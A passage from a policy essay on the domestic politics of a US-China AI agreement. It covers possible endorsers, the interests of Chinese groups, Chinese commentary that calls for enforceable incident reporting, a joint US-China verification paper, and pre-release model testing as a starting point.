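An endorsement from Tom Cotton, the Act's Senate sponsor, would be powerful. Senior military officers or intelligence officials could vouch for the monitoring. Bessent has defended the talks while insisting on the American lead, but he works for the president whose deal he would be judging. Amodei supports export controls and also calls for slowing down, which might reassure some Democrats. Republicans who share Sacks's suspicion would discount his view, and Wagman concedes that it is fair to ask whether a leading company's safety concerns also serve its business.

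A hawkish endorser would probably want something in return. Obama offered funding for American nuclear weapons, a concession that did not directly harm Moscow. The obvious concession for an AI agreement is tighter chip controls, but those would harm China. More money for military AI would be closer to Obama's bargain, but if it paid for larger training runs, it could defeat the purpose of the limit. Spending on computer security or missile defence would not have that drawback.

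A Democratic successor would have more reason to want a deal but would find it harder to defend. Cantwell and her colleagues are already on record in favour, and the Democrats won Congress in the November midterm elections. But a treaty would still need Republican votes in the Senate, and Republicans would have less reason to defer to a Democratic president than to Trump. Some Democrats would be difficult too, as Schumer was over the nuclear statement in Shenzhen.

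Verification would therefore matter more to a Democratic successor. It would provide some of the protection that Trump gets from his own party, and give Republican senators something to approve besides the president's judgement. If Trump's officials had already agreed with China on what counts as a serious incident and run joint tests of monitoring equipment, the Democrat could add limits to a system that a Republican had started. An understanding that depends on Trump and Xi being "in charge" would be worth much less after Trump leaves office in January 2029.

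### Whom Xi has to satisfy

Chinese leaders do not face a Senate vote or a contested election, and Goldfien's argument about autocracies suggests that they need less political cover. They may still need some, since Gorbachev had to overrule his generals and the KGB to accept inspections. There is little public evidence of how Xi's colleagues would react to limits on AI, but the interests of several groups are fairly clear.

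China's armed forces would have to let foreigners learn something about computing sites that may do military work. Their commanders could call that spying, as Khrushchev did. Chinese AI developers would dislike a limit that kept them behind American companies, though they might welcome one that came with better chips. Chinese chipmakers, however, benefit from American export controls, which protect them from Nvidia. Bessent said that Chinese companies had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200 as the country tried to build its own chips. If Xi accepted limits on AI in exchange for chips, he would please some Chinese technology companies but hurt others.

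Xi also has to consider nationalist opinion, which his government has partly shaped. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said in July that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They also expected further American controls to make Chinese companies more self-sufficient. This account makes it easy for Xi to agree to talks, since the Americans appear to have asked for them. But it would make a slowdown harder to explain, because China would have no obvious reason to slow down if it were winning.

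Equal treatment may be Xi's best political protection. Xinhua's report of the Shenzhen meeting twice uses the phrase "respect, fairness and reciprocity". An American president would tell sceptics that inspectors could catch China cheating, but Xi would find it more useful to say that Chinese inspectors were in American data centres on the same terms. He could not say that if the system tracked only chips in China.

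Some Chinese commentary does ask for firmer commitments. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, discussed the November dialogue in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article republished by Wallstreetcn. The article called for the two countries to define what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. It also argued that the incident channel must not remain a verbal promise, and that the governments should settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens to a side that fails to report. The article therefore asks for enforcement, but it doesn't explain how anyone would discover an unreported incident.

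### The joint paper of 24 November

Researchers from China and the West have begun working on verification together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) has 12 authors, including Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong on the Chinese side. It treats verification as a way to widen cooperation rather than a test that China or the United States must pass first. The paper proposes turning broad goals into "concrete, checkable claims" and discusses three approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. These presumably rely, respectively, on auditors, on technical evidence about a model or computation, and on the chips and data centres themselves.

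The authors say the methods vary in maturity and need more research, testing and discussion with governments and companies. They also want both countries to be able to trust the research itself. Such research gives a future leader less political cover than a government agreement would, but it could produce endorsers in both capitals who had examined the same evidence. The AI researchers are unlikely to have the two decades that seismologists had for the test ban.

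Testing models before release may be the easiest place to start. Bessent expects the two governments to exchange testing methods, and Gilad Abiri proposes in Caixin that they next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. If each country promised that its companies would not release models that help users make biological weapons, the other could test any publicly available model itself, without sending inspectors or seeing the developer's code. These tests would not cover models that a company or an army kept secret, just as the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty did not cover underground tests.
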